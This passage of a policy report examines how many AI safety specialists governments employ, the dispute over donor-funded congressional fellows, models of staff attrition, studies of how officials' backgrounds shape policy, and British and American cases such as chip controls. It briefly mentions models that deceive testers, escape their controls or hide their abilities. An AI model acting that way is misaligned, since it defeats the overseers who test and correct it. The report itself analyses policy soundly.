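Several former officials have taken roles at labs. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what is now CAISI, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic. Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, also joined Anthropic. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in 2024, a few months after he stopped running the NSA. Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. None of the four had worked on preventing AI catastrophe before taking office, so they don't count as safety specialists under the definition used here, and their moves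 did not reduce the number of specialists in government.

The moves could still affect policy, because an official who hopes to work for a lab has a reason to be gentle with it. This is a familiar cause of regulatory capture. But banning such moves would make government jobs less attractive, especially to safety researchers, because the labs employ so many people in their field. A common compromise is a waiting period. Senior American officials, for example, generally may not lobby their former agency for a year after they leave.

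Specialists also move into government from AI labs and universities. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to the institute. If government jobs are temporary, some of these people will presumably return to industry and need replacing.

### The dispute over donor-funded fellows

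Fellowships solve part of the pay problem by having donors cover salaries. Critics say this gives the donors' views too much influence, a charge that Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) made in detail. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Open Philanthropy had close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and often prioritizes existential risk.

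By October 2023 Horizon fellows were working for all three of the senators who were leading on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. Another worked for Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, and had come directly from OpenAI. Critics made several separate complaints:

- Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University added that Congress might act on AI only once before losing interest.
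- Raji also thought licensing would protect the leading labs from competitors. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.
- Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have policy interests.
- David Skaggs, a former congressman, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

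Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, replied that the fellowship did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or send fellows to particular offices. He said its fellows disagreed about existential risk. Several Senate offices said that senators made their own decisions and that senior staff supervised the fellows. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. It also argued that licensing would burden the richest labs and spare smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy.

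A 2022 Open Philanthropy document found by Politico weakens the screening claim. It said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon had since dropped the language. The first group may therefore have leaned towards people worried about catastrophe, even if later groups did not.

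Conservatives have since taken up the charge. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focused on export controls, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Many security hawks with no interest in effective altruism want the same controls, so the bill alone is weak evidence of the fellow's influence.

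The Bull Moose Project, a conservative campaign group, says in *The $43 Billion Machine* that fellowships funded by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) have embedded sympathisers in Senate offices, several departments and NIST. It says the fellowships are part of a network whose political donations go almost entirely to Democrats. The donors may be that partisan, but the congressional placements don't fit the pattern well. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones.

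Horizon also told the newspaper that its donors span the ideological spectrum, which outsiders can't easily check. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave 39% of that. Another 58% came through three large organisations that pass on money for other donors without naming them in these filings. One of the three, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, has long handled grants for Open Philanthropy. The couple's share of the total could therefore be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

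Both organisations pointed out in 2023 that other groups also pay for congressional fellows, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Horizon has since funded these two groups. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $240,000 for TechCongress and $150,000 for AAAS. The sums are small, and AAAS was sending scientists to Congress decades before Horizon existed, so the comparison is still partly valid.

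Horizon's best defence is that the host chooses the fellow and directs the work. This would stop a donor from giving orders, but donors can still have influence through the selection of applicants. If the people who choose applicants find worries about extinction reasonable, and most of the experts they offer share them, an office may get advice from one school of thought without anyone intending it. Some fellows have published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI, which suggests that Horizon does not select very strictly for these views.

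An office that refused a donor-funded fellow would often rely more on company briefings, which are also biased. Zwetsloot himself said that government offices should ideally have permanent experts and that he hoped fellowships would become unnecessary. Until Congress pays for those experts, publishing each fellow's funding and recent employers would meet Skaggs's objection with little effort. It would not satisfy Stretton, who doesn't want fellows working on such issues at all.

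### A model of the number of specialists

Whether governments catch up depends on how many specialists leave as well as how many arrive. If *N* is the number this year, *a* is attrition (the share who leave in a year) and *h* is the number of new hires, then:

*next year's number = (1 − a) × N + h*

The number of specialists levels off when as many leave each year as arrive. This happens at *h ÷ a*, where *h* is the number hired each year and *a* is the annual attrition rate. If a government hires 40 specialists a year, the total levels off at about 133 with 30% attrition and about 267 with 15%. Halving attrition therefore has the same long-run effect as doubling recruitment.

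Lower attrition also produces a more experienced staff. At 30% attrition, people stay for a little over three years on average, and in the long run only about a third of the team has been there for at least three years. At 15%, the average stay is almost seven years, and 61% of the team has been there for at least three. Experience matters for evaluation because someone who arrived after the last generation of models may not know which tests failed on it.

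Actual attrition varies widely. About 6% of American civil servants left the government in fiscal 2023, while more than a third of CISA's staff left after Trump returned to office. In a two-year fellowship, about half the fellows leave each year unless their hosts hire them. If TechCongress keeps placing 15 people a year and 27% of them become congressional staff, it adds about four staff members a year.

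An earlier AI Security Institute page listed over 30 technical staff at UK AISI, which now has more than 100. If that increase took two years, the institute must have hired about 42 technical people a year at 15% annual attrition, or 50 a year at 30%. Hiring at the same pace would eventually bring it to about 280 technical staff at the lower attrition rate, but only about 170 at the higher one. Recent growth is therefore a poor guide to the institute's future size unless one also knows how many people are leaving.

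Funding limits CAISI's size. It has around 30 staff, so at 30% attrition it needs nine hires a year to replace departures, and at 15% it needs four or five. Better retention would not make it larger unless Congress paid for more posts. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 per person, 133 specialists would cost about $47 million a year and 267 about $93 million.

Labs start with more people and grow by a percentage each year, while the government in the model hires a fixed number. If the 373 safety staff in Olson's count grew by 21% a year, the rate in the 2025 tally, the labs would have about 970 after five years. The government would grow from 100 to 128 or 193, depending on attrition. The labs' staff would go from 3.7 times the government's to 7.6 or 5.0 times. To grow as fast as the labs at 15% attrition, the government would need to hire 36 people in the first year and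 77 in the fifth.

### Elections, disasters, pay reform and state offices

The table starts each case with 100 specialists.

| Case | Hires per year | Attrition | After 5 years | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High attrition | 40 | 30% | 128 | 133 |
| Pay reform improves retention | 40 | 15% | 193 | 267 |
| A disaster doubles hiring | 80 | 30% | 239 | 267 |
| An election drives out half the staff in year 3 | 40 | 15%, except 50% in year 3 | 156 | 267 |

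The election in the last case sets growth back by about three years. Something similar happened in 2025, when the new administration quickly pushed out most of the AI experts whom agencies had hired under Biden and then looked for workers with the same skills, according to an article quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired by Biden* (2025). Many of those experts had been working on tax filing or Social Security waiting times rather than safety. But agencies can easily dismiss new federal employees during their probationary period, so a newly built safety team would be among the easiest to cut. If elections like this came every four years, the number of specialists would never get near 267.

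The midterms will change Congress's staff sooner. In the House, the majority party usually controls about two-thirds of the money for committee staff, so many Republican aides will lose their jobs in January 2027 and Democrats will have vacancies to fill. Horizon and TechCongress fellows will be obvious candidates. But total expertise may not change much if Democrats hire specialists while Republicans let theirs go.

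After an AI disaster, a government could get money for safety staff quickly, but finding qualified people would probably take longer. The United States hired more than 50,000 airport screeners in about a year after the attacks of September 2001. A government can train a screener in weeks, but someone who can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities may need years of research experience. Suddenly doubling the number of AI hires would probably mean taking less qualified people or outbidding the labs, which would also want more safety staff.

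Pay reform is slower than emergency hiring, but it doesn't depend on a disaster. Congress could create a technical allowance like UK AISI's, which an agency can add without raising every civil servant's salary. Paying 30 people an extra $100,000 each would cost CAISI $3 million a year. That is nearly a third of its current appropriation, but only 3% of the $100 million that Obernolte and Trahan first proposed.

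State offices could make government expertise less fragile, because a president can't dismiss state employees. New York's RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers, and California and Illinois will need people who can understand the reports and audits their laws require. Specialists who lost federal jobs could move to Albany or Sacramento and keep working on the same companies. But states would recruit from the same small group as CAISI, and they can't offer access to classified intelligence or weapons laboratories. If New York hired ten people from CAISI, it would greatly weaken the federal testing centre without increasing the number of specialists in government.

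## Whether officials' backgrounds change policy in other fields

A government could hire 200 safety specialists and keep them for years without changing its decisions. Most AI policies are too new to show whether specialists change them, but researchers have studied whether officials' backgrounds affect the decisions of judges, central bankers and purchasing officers. It is hard to tell whether an official's background changed the decisions or a leader who already wanted those decisions picked an official likely to make them. In the second case, hiring more people with that background would change little unless the leaders changed too.

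### Why officials become experts

Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask why anyone in a government job would bother to become an expert. Mastering an agency's records, procedures and policy details takes a lot of effort, and other employers place little value on it. In their model, "zealots" care about policy and "slackers" care only about pay. The model has two periods:

1. The legislature decides how much discretion to give a new official, meaning how far she may move policy from its default.
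2. The official, who knows whether she is a zealot, decides whether to pay the cost of becoming an expert.
3. Events push the outcome up or down. Only an expert knows by how much before she acts.
4. The official sets policy within her limits.
5. She decides whether to stay. Outside jobs pay more, and she might lose her post even if she wants to keep it.
6. If she stays, the legislature sets her discretion again, this time knowing whether she is an expert. If she goes, a newcomer takes over.

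An example with invented numbers shows why discretion matters. Suppose the legislature wants a safety rule to have a strictness of 0 in practice. Without adjustment, it will be 10 (too strict), 0 or −10 (too lax), with equal probability. A zealot wants it to be 2. Her discretion is the maximum number of points by which she may adjust the rule in either direction.

| Official | Possible results | Legislature's average error |
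|---|---|---|
| Anyone with no discretion | 10, 0 or −10 | 6.7 |
| Zealot without expertise, 10 points of discretion | 12, 2 or −8 | 7.3 |
| Expert zealot, 10 points of discretion | 2, 2 or 0 | 1.3 |
| Expert zealot, unlimited discretion | 2, 2 or 2 | 2.0 |

The legislature gives no discretion to an official it believes to be ignorant, because she would only pull the rule towards her own goal. It gives an expert 10 points of discretion, because her knowledge removes far more error than her bias adds. A zealot has a reason to learn, because expertise and the discretion that comes with it cut her average distance from her own goal from 7.3 points to 0.7. Discretion is worth nothing to a slacker, who does not care how strict the rule is, so he never learns and leaves for better pay.

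An expert zealot will want to stay if:

*policy gain ≥ (w − r) + q × c*

Here *w* is pay outside government, *r* is government pay, *q* is the share of potential officials who are zealots and *c* is the cost of becoming an expert. The policy gain compares what the official could do as a trusted expert with what an uninformed newcomer would do. A higher share of zealots makes it easier for a zealot to leave, because the replacement is more likely to be another zealot who will learn the job and pursue the same goal.

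The model has two stable results. In one, officials get no discretion, nobody learns and everyone leaves after one period. In the other, zealots learn, stay and bend policy somewhat towards their own views. The legislature would prefer experts with no views of their own, but it can't have them, because such people have no reason to learn. Gailmard and Patty show that expertise fails to develop when any of these is extreme enough:

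- officials are very likely to lose their jobs
- nearly all potential officials are zealots
- zealots want something very different from what the legislature wants
- government pay is far below outside pay
- expertise is very costly to acquire

Several of these conditions could apply to AI agencies. Collin Burns lost the top job at CAISI within days, and a researcher who leaves OpenAI for government may take an 85% pay cut. The gap between what zealots and politicians want may matter even more. In the example, if the zealot wanted a strictness of 15, the legislature would do best to give her no discretion, however much she knew. A president who thinks AI takeover is a hoax has the same reason to ignore an expert who thinks it is likely.

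AI safety doesn't fit the model perfectly, because labs pay for much of the relevant skill. Specialists can therefore join a government already trained, so it doesn't have to persuade them to learn the technical part. But someone who cares only about pay might learn to test AI models at CAISI and then sell that skill to a lab, which the model rules out. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) find that the personnel rules that separate slackers from zealots differ considerably in agencies where expertise has value in the private sector. Gailmard and Patty's argument applies better to knowledge that is harder to use in another job, such as knowledge of classified threats or of how to get the Commerce Department to act.

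Job security may not be essential either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* describes the Steamboat Inspection Service, which experts ran while American politicians were filling the Post Office with loyalists. Politicians took it for granted that an expert should lead the service. One case can't refute a general model, but it suggests that politicians may protect expertise even when no law requires it, if they can see why they need it.

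### How economists gained influence

Economists have more influence on policy than other social scientists, but politicians often ignore their advice. Berman and Hirschman point out that American economists largely control monetary policy through the Federal Reserve and have their own White House office, the Council of Economic Advisers. Yet Congress has never passed a carbon tax, though thousands of them have called for one.

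*Do economists make policies?* (Hirschman and Berman, 2014) explains this by separating three kinds of influence. First, economists have professional authority, so people listen to them on many subjects. Second, some hold posts inside institutions, where they can make decisions or at least be present when decisions are made. Third, people who aren't economists use economists' tools and habits of thought. For example, a transport official uses economics when she compares the cost of a crash barrier with the value of the lives it saves, even if no economist advises her.

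This third kind of influence can last after the experts leave. In Niskanen Center's *Did Economists Move Democrats to the Right?*, Berman describes an "economic style" of reasoning that focuses on choice, incentives and costs, and is closer to an introductory economics course than to academic research. She argues that once this style became part of how government worked, it limited which policies officials considered, particularly Democratic officials. Her evidence is historical, so it is hard to know how policy would have developed without economists. Broader political changes could have made both economists and market-friendly policies more popular.

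Safety specialists could gain influence in the same three ways. Shared tools might suit them best, because they don't require the specialist to have much power or to stay long. A standard test for dangerous capabilities can still affect decisions after its inventor returns to a lab. But officials also tend to focus on what their tools can measure. An agency with good tests for hacking and poor ones for loss of control may gradually come to treat hacking as the main danger.

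### Judges who took an economics course

Some of the best evidence that ideas can change officials' decisions comes from the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges. From 1976 to 1998, it gave American judges an intensive two-week economics course at a beach hotel, with expenses paid. Lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended. Pro-business foundations and corporations provided much of the money.

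In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) tested whether the course changed judges' decisions. They used about 200,000 federal appeals court cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from the trial courts from 1992 to 2003. Judges who choose an economics course may differ from those who don't, so the main analysis leaves out judges who never attended. It measures how each judge's decisions changed after the course, compared with colleagues on the same court who attended earlier or later.

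Two features make this comparison more convincing. The course was full for much of its history and admitted judges in order of application, so they couldn't easily choose their year. Courts also generally assign cases at random, which means that trained judges were not simply getting different cases. The study found that:

- Appeals judges used more of the language of economics in their opinions. The increase was about 0.3 standard deviations in the short run, and about half a standard deviation for those who attended before 1987.
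- They became more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies. The rise was 16 to 17 percentage points, although another passage in the paper calls it 15 percent, which could mean a smaller change.
- Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, and their sentences grew about 20% longer.

These are large effects for two weeks of classes, and the true effects may be smaller. In several versions of the analysis, judges were already voting against the agencies more often in the three years before they attended. Adding controls removes this trend, but Ash and colleagues accept that some judges may have signed up because their views were already changing. The results for language and for votes against agencies also disappear if the analysis gives equal weight to every case, instead of to every judge in every year.

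The results for drug crimes suggest that the content of the course mattered. Friedman used his lectures to argue for legalising recreational drugs. After the course, the probability of a prison sentence rose by 8 percentage points for other crimes but by only 4 for drug crimes, and that smaller rise could be due to chance. If the course had simply made judges more conservative, one might expect the rise to be as large for drug crimes. This evidence is weak because the difference between the two rises is not very precisely estimated.

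Judges have much more discretion than most officials. They hold their posts for life, and the Supreme Court reviews fewer than 1% of appeals court decisions. In an earlier draft, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017) found that after *United States v. Booker*, a Supreme Court ruling that gave judges even more freedom in sentencing, judges who had taken the course gave sentences 20% longer than other judges did. The later version of the paper doesn't use sentencing data from after that ruling, so this result deserves less weight. The result fits Gailmard and Patty's view that an official's beliefs matter only as far as she is free to act on them.

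A similar course on AI risk would probably have less effect on civil servants, who can rarely decide anything alone. It might work better on people who do decide, such as a Commerce Secretary considering whether to suspend a model. In another study that Ash and colleagues cite, utility regulators, who could apply what they learned straight away, set prices more in line with standard financial theory if they had taken finance training.

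The subject matter also differs. Economists with academic reputations to protect taught the judges a mature set of ideas that helped with cases they heard every month. Ash and colleagues think this made the teaching more persuasive, since the judges would have noticed crude propaganda. AI safety experts disagree about basic questions, including how likely a catastrophe is. A two-week course could still explain how models work and why their developers can't fully control them, but it couldn't teach an equally settled method for making decisions.

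The course also did not clearly improve the judges' decisions. Later judges did not cite the trained judges' opinions more often, though earlier research found that parties were less likely to appeal their antitrust decisions, which is more encouraging. Whether ruling against an environmental agency more often is good depends mostly on what one thinks of the agency. A training programme for officials on AI risk would face the same objection, particularly if donors with strong views paid for it.

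Henry Manne, who founded the course, once asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, stressing the course's relevance to antitrust law, and all eleven paid. The study's main comparison includes only about 100 antitrust cases, too few to tell whether the course affected antitrust decisions in the way the companies wanted.

### Central bankers' careers

Unlike a short course, a career can shape someone for decades. In *Paper Autonomy, Private Ambition*, Adolph (2003) compared central bankers' careers with inflation in twenty rich democracies over half a century. Inflation was lower under central bankers who had worked in private finance and higher under those who had worked elsewhere in government. The effect was about as large as that of a central bank's legal independence, as usually measured. Many economists had seen legal independence as the main way to keep inflation low.

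Adolph's 2013 book, *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics*, extends the argument to dozens of central banks, including some in developing countries. He also writes in *The Missing Politics of Central Banks* that boards full of former financiers produce higher unemployment in countries with weak labour movements, such as the United States and Britain.

Adolph gives two reasons why a past career might matter. People who work in finance for years may come to see low inflation as the main purpose of monetary policy. They may also hope to return to finance, which gives them a reason to please the banks that could hire them. He calls these potential employers "shadow principals" because they influence an official without having any formal authority over her. His statistical tests suggest that both explanations are partly true.

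The incentive to please future employers is strong because many central bankers leave early. Federal Reserve governors can serve for 14 years, but from 1950 to 2000 the median governor left after 5.2 years.

Selection is harder to rule out here than in the study of judges, because nobody assigns people to careers at random. People who already dislike inflation may choose to work in finance. Governments also choose central bankers partly for their views, and Adolph cites studies finding that more conservative parties in the United States and Germany appoint people who are tougher on inflation. Some of the apparent effect of a central banker's career could therefore be due to the preferences of the government that appointed her.

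Other researchers disagree about which part of a background matters. Göhlmann and Vaubel (2005), in *The Educational and Professional Background of Central Bankers*, largely support Adolph. They find that former bankers, businesspeople and central bank staff dislike inflation most, and former trade unionists and politicians least. But Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2024), in *Party Affiliation Rather than Former Occupation*, find that governors who belong to a political party, left or right, are more tolerant of inflation, and that former occupation makes little difference once they account for party membership.

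If Neuenkirch and Neumeier are right, the number of former safety researchers in government would be a poor guide to policy, and it would be better to ask whom those officials depend on for their jobs. A safety researcher who owes her post to the White House might behave more like other White House appointees than like her old colleagues. A lab that might rehire her would be what Adolph calls a shadow principal.

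Officials' personal experience also seems to affect policy. *The life experience of central bankers and monetary policy decisions* (2025) uses the careers and birth dates of central bankers in more than 200 countries to estimate how much inflation each would expect, based on the inflation they had lived through as adults. These estimates help to predict the interest rates they set. Living through high inflation apparently makes central bankers take the danger more seriously than reading about it does.

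No official or specialist has lived through an AI catastrophe, though specialists have studied the possibility and some have watched models deceive testers or escape their controls. If central bankers are careful because of what they remember, even well-informed officials may find it hard to treat extinction from AI as a real possibility. A smaller disaster might change this, but officials who had lived through a major AI cyberattack might then prepare mostly for another cyberattack.

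### Purchasing officers

Government purchasing produces millions of priced decisions, so researchers can measure how much individual officials matter. Michael Best, Jonas Hjort and David Szakonyi did this in a 2023 paper using 16 million public purchases in Russia. Some officials buy for several organisations, and organisations use several officials, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each separately. Officials and organisations together accounted for 39% of the variation in prices paid for the same narrowly defined goods.

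The paper also found that a policy's effect can depend on who carries it out. Russia gave domestic suppliers an advantage in some auctions, which substantially improved purchasing where the officials in charge were ineffective, but not where they were good at their jobs.

This is good evidence that individual officials affect results, but it offers little guidance on which people to hire. The study measures how well officials buy things, not what they believe or where they worked before. The officials also had clear goals and quick feedback, since anyone can see that one hospital paid twice as much as another for the same gloves. An AI agency could use similar feedback to improve its hacking tests, but it can't compare results to learn which of its officials are best at preventing extinction.

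In a 2023 paper, Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu studied whether officials work less well under a president they oppose. They matched American federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees changed with each administration but career civil servants stayed, so at any given time many of them were working for a president of the other party.

The researchers then looked at officers who manage government contracts. When the presidency passed from one party to the other, some officers stayed in the same job but were now under a president they opposed, or one they supported. Cost overruns were about 8% higher on contracts managed by officers whose party was out of power. Because the study follows the same people over time, differences between the people who become Democrats and those who become Republicans can't explain the result. The researchers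 think the main cause was lower morale.

Safety specialists might likewise do worse work under a government that dismisses their concerns, even if they stay, and this would not show up in a count of specialists. But party loyalty is different from belief in AI risk, which people in both parties hold. Some specialists might also work harder under a hostile administration if they thought nobody else in government was watching the labs. The contract officers had no comparable reason to think their effort would save lives.

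### Information without new staff

Hiring specialists may be unnecessary if existing officials change policy when given good evidence. Ash and colleagues cite an experimental study involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, published in 2021 by Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini. In one part, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy research, and changed their beliefs when they heard them.

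In another part of the study, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Random selection rules out the possibility that only curious mayors heard the evidence. The mayors had the power to act on the evidence, and the policy was cheap, uncontroversial and likely to raise money.

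American cities were slower to act even on evidence they had produced themselves. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed 30 cities that had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to government communications, such as the wording of a letter. The cities adopted the tested changes after only 27% of the trials, and strong results did not make adoption much more likely.

The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had already been sending the letter or message before the trial. If it had, it adopted the change about two-thirds of the time, compared with about one time in eight for a new kind of message. Rewording an existing letter is easy, but a new letter needs someone to keep sending it. The researchers conclude that organisational inertia was a leading reason cities did not adopt changes.

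This makes it less likely that a convincing report will be enough to change AI policy. A mayor can check within a year whether reminder letters brought in more money, but nobody can run a trial in which half the world's governments delay a dangerous model. Restricting the labs would also cost far more than sending a letter. Specialists could make use of inertia by building safety tests into procedures that agencies already use. A test that the Pentagon had to run before buying any AI system would be more likely to survive than a separate programme that needed new money every year.

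Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff worked with an AI policy organisation to email more than 7,000 American state legislators, randomly varying the content. Some emails contained expert information about AI, some told a story about a person affected by it, and others carried a plain message. Legislators were more likely to engage with the organisation's material if they received the expert information or a story than if they received the plain message, and the stories worked about as well as the expert information.

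The legislators had considerable power, since states can pass their own AI laws, but the experiment measured clicks and interest in a webinar rather than votes or bills. It also did not focus on extinction. As with ControlAI's briefings in Britain, legislators paid attention to AI when someone asked them to. An email can prompt that attention, but a law also needs a text, votes and an agency that can carry it out.

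## What safety-minded officials have changed in AI policy

People who worry about catastrophic risk from AI have set up a testing body in London, run tests in Washington, helped write American chip controls and drafted part of Europe's rules. For each case, this section covers what they wanted, what the government adopted, whether it would probably have done so without them, and whether the policy lasted.

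Some of these officials, such as Jade Leung, Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, are safety specialists in the strict sense. So is Jason Matheny, who studied extinction risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he served in the Biden White House. Ian Hogarth is a borderline case, an investor who had written publicly about the danger from AI. The state legislators Scott Wiener and Alex Bores had not worked on AI safety before they took office, but they wrote their bills with advocates who had.

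### Britain's testing institute

In April 2023 Hogarth wrote in the Financial Times that companies were racing towards "God-like AI" and needed to slow down. He imagined confining the most dangerous research to one highly secure facility and banning it everywhere else. Two months later Rishi Sunak's government chose him to chair its new AI taskforce.

Ministers had announced the £100 million taskforce that April, mainly to build up British AI and encourage its use. In May Sunak met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis at Downing Street. He told The New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even them. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute. Sunak was evidently worried before Hogarth started, so Britain would probably have set up some safety body without him.

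Hogarth built UK AISI as a research organisation that could recruit people like Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind on ways for humans to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A civil service unit that commissioned reports from universities would also have answered Sunak's concern, but it would have been much weaker. Leung became UK AISI's chief technology officer and also advised Keir Starmer, Sunak's successor, on AI. According to Transformer, UK AISI seems to have more influence across its government than CAISI does, partly because it works with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre.

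The institute is now working under its third prime minister, and it has continued even though the department that housed it no longer exists, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Other countries have also borrowed from it. Leung visited Australian officials in 2025, and Australia has since opened its own centre, though it might have done so without the visit.

No binding law on frontier AI has followed. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Some 20 months later, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* complained that there was still no bill or consultation. This did not change when Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026. In October his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to look at stronger legal protections and at reporting of serious AI incidents. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a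 research body, replied that the plans gave regulators no new power and put no obligation on AI developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*.

The institute's success may have made a law seem less urgent. Narayan said in August that Britain could legislate if voluntary testing stopped giving enough protection. He also said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the big Western companies, according to International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety Tests*. The voluntary approach would have been much harder for him to defend without the institute's testers. But Labour also wanted AI investment, which would have been a reason to delay a law anyway.

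Some safety-minded people also did not want the institute to have legal powers. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a former senior adviser to the technology secretary, co-wrote a 2024 report for the Tony Blair Institute which recommended that the institute remain a scientific body rather than become a regulator. The report also opposed creating a single new AI regulator. Employees of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta helped develop it, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*. The first recommendation is defensible, since a lab may show more to scientists who cannot fine it, but Britain then never gave the legal powers to anyone else.

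More than three years after Hogarth called for a slowdown, Britain can test frontier models very well but has no way to stop one. *Guardrails for Growth*, a report by a committee of MPs, calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator, separate from UK AISI, with power to pause risky training and block releases. Ministers would decide how much risk was acceptable, UK AISI would supply the evidence and the regulator would enforce the limits. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists ten weaknesses the committee found, including that nobody has a legal right of access to models. In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko has proposed amendments to a cybersecurity bill that concern statutory powers for UK AISI.

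### The 2022 chip controls

The American ban on selling advanced AI chips to China is probably the most consequential policy that people from AI policy institutes helped make. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, and it also restricted sales of the machines that make such chips. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called the rules a landmark in US-China relations.

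The idea came largely from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny led. The commission recommended export controls in a 2021 report. CSET's Saif Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to control chips and chipmaking equipment. Open Philanthropy, the donor that later created the Horizon fellowship, provided most of CSET's founding money.

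By 2021 all four had joined the Biden administration, along with Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. The Wire China (2025) interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials about what happened next:

1. During the presidential transition, the group received instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment.
2. With backing from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, they extended the plan to AI chips. They also used a rule that lets Washington control foreign goods made with American technology.
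3. Biden approved the plan by early 2022 but told his staff to keep it narrow.
4. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential equipment, went slowly.
5. In August 2022 China held large military exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi's visit. Officials decided to move faster, and published the rules in October without waiting for their allies.

Former officials described Chhabra as a key architect who got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. Neither he nor most of the others count as safety specialists, and McGuire came from nuclear arms control. These officials mainly wanted to keep America ahead of China in a technology with military uses, and most of them would have supported that goal whatever they thought about the risk of extinction from AI.

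They did, however, share a belief that was common in AI labs and rare in government. McGuire told Mallaby in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that the group's theory was that models would keep getting much better as developers used more computing power. Some officials were certain of this. McGuire thought it a strong possibility and judged the controls worthwhile either way. The officials acted a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few politicians had any reason to think about AI chips.

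Some export controls would probably have come without safety-minded officials. Donald Trump's first administration had already restricted sales to Huawei, devised the legal technique that the Biden team used, and pressed the Dutch to withhold advanced chipmaking machines. But it targeted particular companies. Banning sales of a whole class of AI chips to an entire country required someone to think those chips were unusually important, and another administration might not have concluded that until 2023 or later.

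A 2023 dispute is further evidence that staff made a difference. Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips, the A800 and H800, that it could still sell to China. According to one person who spoke to The Wire China, the Commerce Department proposed allowing a chip roughly equivalent to the A800. The White House and three other agencies rejected this, and the final rules banned both the A800 and the H800.

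The controls outlasted Biden, but the Trump administration has applied them erratically. It blocked another of Nvidia's weaker chips, the H20, in April 2025, then reversed that decision in July and took a 15% cut of sales in return in August. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. Much of the National Security Council's expert staff had gone by then, and one former official compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". Nvidia's lobbyists had failed to stop Biden's rules, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, made his case directly to Trump.

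The effect of the controls is disputed. Chinese developers say a shortage of computing power holds them back, and McGuire attributes the shortage to the ban. But smugglers get chips into China, and McGuire acknowledges that Chinese companies can legally train models on American cloud services. Mallaby supported the policy in 2022 but now doubts it because he estimates that China's models are only three to six months behind.

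The effect on existential risk is even harder to judge. A longer lead would make it safer for American labs to slow down, but the controls did not require them to. China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals, and the dispute may have made an agreement on AI safety harder to reach. Someone who thinks such an agreement is the best hope could reasonably conclude that the officials changed policy in a way that set safety back.

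### The 2023 executive order

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 came closer to what safety specialists had asked for. It used the Defense Production Act, the same 1950 law that Pete Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic, to make developers tell the government about their most powerful models. They had to report on:

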